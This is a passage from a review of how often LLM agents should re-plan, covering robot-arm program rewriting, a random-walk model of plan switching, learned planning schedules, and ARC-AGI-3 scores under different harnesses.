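The effect of re-planning more often was less certain. Re-planning every two actions gave the highest completion rate in ten of the 12 combinations, but the lead was statistically significant in only two, and Wang and colleagues conclude that a shorter interval isn't clearly better. However, their tests treat each combination separately, and 50 trials are too few to detect a small difference. If the three intervals were equally good, a given one would have about a one in 1,800 chance of coming first in at least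 ten of the 12 combinations, assuming no ties and independent results. A small benefit from re-planning every two actions therefore seems likely.

That benefit may come from being allowed more requests for a plan, rather than from the shorter interval itself. On a task of k actions, the planner that re-planned every two actions could request a plan from the model up to k times, while the one with the longest interval could do so only twice. Each extra request was a chance to correct a mistake or add one, and Wang and colleagues observed both.

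*VLCP* (Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. In this system, GPT-5.5 looks at a simulated scene and writes a short Python program that controls a robot arm. After every 50 time steps, the model looks again and rewrites the program, about ten times per episode. In the comparison condition, it wrote one program for all 500 steps. Each condition had one attempt at each of 57 tasks.

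| Tasks | One program | Rewritten every 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up objects | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Kitchen scenes | 1 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Living-room scenes | 0 of 17 | 4 of 17 |
| All | 2 of 57 (3.5%) | 20 of 57 (35.1%) |

The overall difference is far too large to be due to chance. Naouali and colleagues say the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in any of the three groups, but intervals calculated from these counts do overlap in the two smaller groups.

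The cause of the gap is less certain than its size. According to the printed instructions, each program "only needs to handle the *next* phase of the task", and the one worked example that Naouali and colleagues print covers only closing the gripper. They describe the comparison system as identical except that it doesn't re-plan. If it used the same instructions, the model may have written only the first phase and had no chance to write the rest. In that case, much of the gap would come from the prompt. Re-running the single-program version with instructions to cover the whole task would settle the question.

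The recordings do show the model correcting mistakes. In 55 of 75 pick-and-place episodes, the gripper closed without lifting the object, and in 15 of those (27.3%) a later program picked it up, typically three rewrites after the miss. In one case, the model wrote that the gripper had closed before the hand was low enough, and the new program moved the hand further down. Naouali and colleagues say that a single program has a recovery rate of zero by construction. That is too strong, because the program reads the positions of the arm and the objects at every time step, so it could check whether the object had risen and try again without calling the model.

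The experiments didn't test intervals other than 50 steps, so 50 may not be the best choice. The median rewrite took 19 seconds. A simulation can be paused for that long, but a real object that is slipping or rolling would keep moving in the meantime.

### Why frequent re-planning can make a model waver

Wang and colleagues also tested re-planning without warm-starting, their usual practice of including the previous plan and a record of which actions had worked in the prompt. Removing this information lowered the completion rate in 21 of 24 comparisons, and in some scenes the planner stopped working altogether. Part of the loss must come from the missing record of failures, because without information about why a placement failed, the model may choose it again. A planner that starts afresh each time can also keep switching between plans.

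A simple example shows how expensive that can be. A player stands in the middle of a corridor with an exit 12 cells away on either side. Both exits are equally good, so any plan that keeps to one direction takes 12 moves. Now suppose the player makes a new plan every k moves and picks a side at random each time. The walk then consists of blocks of k moves, and each exit is n/k blocks away, where n is 12. A random walk takes (n/k)² blocks on average to reach either end, so the expected number of moves is

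k × (n/k)² = n²/k

The player needs 144 moves on average when re-planning after every move, 48 when re-planning every three moves, and 24 when re-planning every six. All the wasted moves come from switching between exits, as no single plan contains a mistake. A real model would waste fewer moves if it usually preferred the same exit, and none if it saw its old plan and kept to it. But a player who rarely re-plans finds out late if the chosen exit is blocked.

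Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, describe this trade-off formally. A new plan is worth making if the expected improvement over the old plan exceeds the cost of planning, which they write as

C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

The first two terms are the tokens and the time that planning takes. The third is the harm from instability, such as backtracking or switching between goals, which grows with how often the model plans and shrinks as the plans get better. Paglieri and colleagues don't measure this third term directly. An old plan becomes less useful as the situation changes, so the benefit of a new one grows with time and rises sharply after something unexpected happens.

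One experiment on how often to re-plan used Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, in two environments. Crafter is a survival game inspired by Minecraft, and the other is a search through a network in which the player sees only the nearby part. In every condition, the model chose one action at a time and saw the result. Only the frequency of planning varied: never, at every step, or every two, four, eight or more steps. An intermediate frequency worked best in both environments, over 100 runs each.

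This comparison isolates the effect of re-planning better than most because the agent had the same observations in both conditions. Planning at every step did worse than planning at intervals. Action-chunking theory supports a similar approach for learned controllers, but its reasoning concerns small physical deviations rather than changes of plan.

The result comes from one model, which isn't a reasoning model. A reasoning model thinks before every action whether or not the prompt asks for a plan, so a program can't easily make it plan less often. It can also waver if it loses its earlier reasoning, as GPT-OSS apparently did in Spatial-Gym. Showing it the old plan should help, but the robot experiments suggest a drawback. When models could see the old plan, they tended to fix fewer of its existing violations, although they also broke fewer of the rules it had obeyed.

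Another solution is to let the model decide when to plan. Paglieri and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B on example games with plans at varied intervals, then used reinforcement learning with a small penalty for each token used for planning. The trained agents made a plan, followed it and revised it when necessary. They learned faster than agents trained the same way without plans, and reached difficult goals more consistently. They could also follow plans written by people, which helped them collect diamonds, the last achievement in Crafter, which they couldn't do alone.

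### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

All the tasks so far come with a stated goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced turn-based games with no stated rules or goal. A player has to press buttons, see what changes and work out what counts as winning, so planning the whole game in one response isn't possible. People could solve all the games, while leading models scored below 1% in March 2026.

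By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved the benchmark, but only in one of the two setups described in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. In the other, called a provider adapter, the system preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so that the model can reuse its earlier work. The table gives the score and total cost at four levels of reasoning effort.

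| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The adapted setup scored higher and cost less at every level of reasoning effort. More reasoning per request also lowered the total cost, because the model finished the games in fewer actions. In the standard setup, extra effort made up for some of what the model lost between requests, but even maximum effort left it 36 points behind the adapted setup.

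*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with an adapter. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The gap had shrunk but was still about 30 points.

In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) credits the September result to the harness, the program that connects a model to a test. The harness does account for the gap, since the same model at the same effort scored so differently. But according to ARC Prize, the adapter preserves the model's earlier work and doesn't supply solutions. The adapter also both keeps the reasoning and condenses the conversation, so we can't tell from the scores how much each change contributed.

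Trimming the history helped Gemma3 12B keep a running sum, because the latest total contained everything it needed. But in ARC-AGI-3, the current screen doesn't show the rules that the player has worked out or the ideas it has ruled out. GPT-6 Astra wrote the rules of each game as short logical statements and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state. A model that loses this work has to repeat some of its experiments, which uses extra actions.

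*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), which recorded people thinking aloud as they played, notes that both people and language models guess some of the rules before testing them, by analogy with familiar things. It also notes that many of the rules can be seen in what changes on the screen right after an action. In games whose rules contradict common sense, players would have to explore more, and short plans might remain the better choice for longer.

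Once a player knows a game's rules, the rest of a level is more like an ordinary puzzle, and the player can plan further ahead. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so it can't have spent many on trial and error. Work on much smaller models also suggests that a model should learn how a game responds before planning in it. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 1.5B to play Sokoban from an unfamiliar text format. Reinforcement learning alone raised its solve rate from 16.3% to 25.6%, but the share of levels it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 47.3% to 34.0%, a sign that it had settled on a narrow set of moves. When they trained it to describe the board and predict the results of its actions before reinforcement learning, the two figures reached 59.8% and 69.5%.
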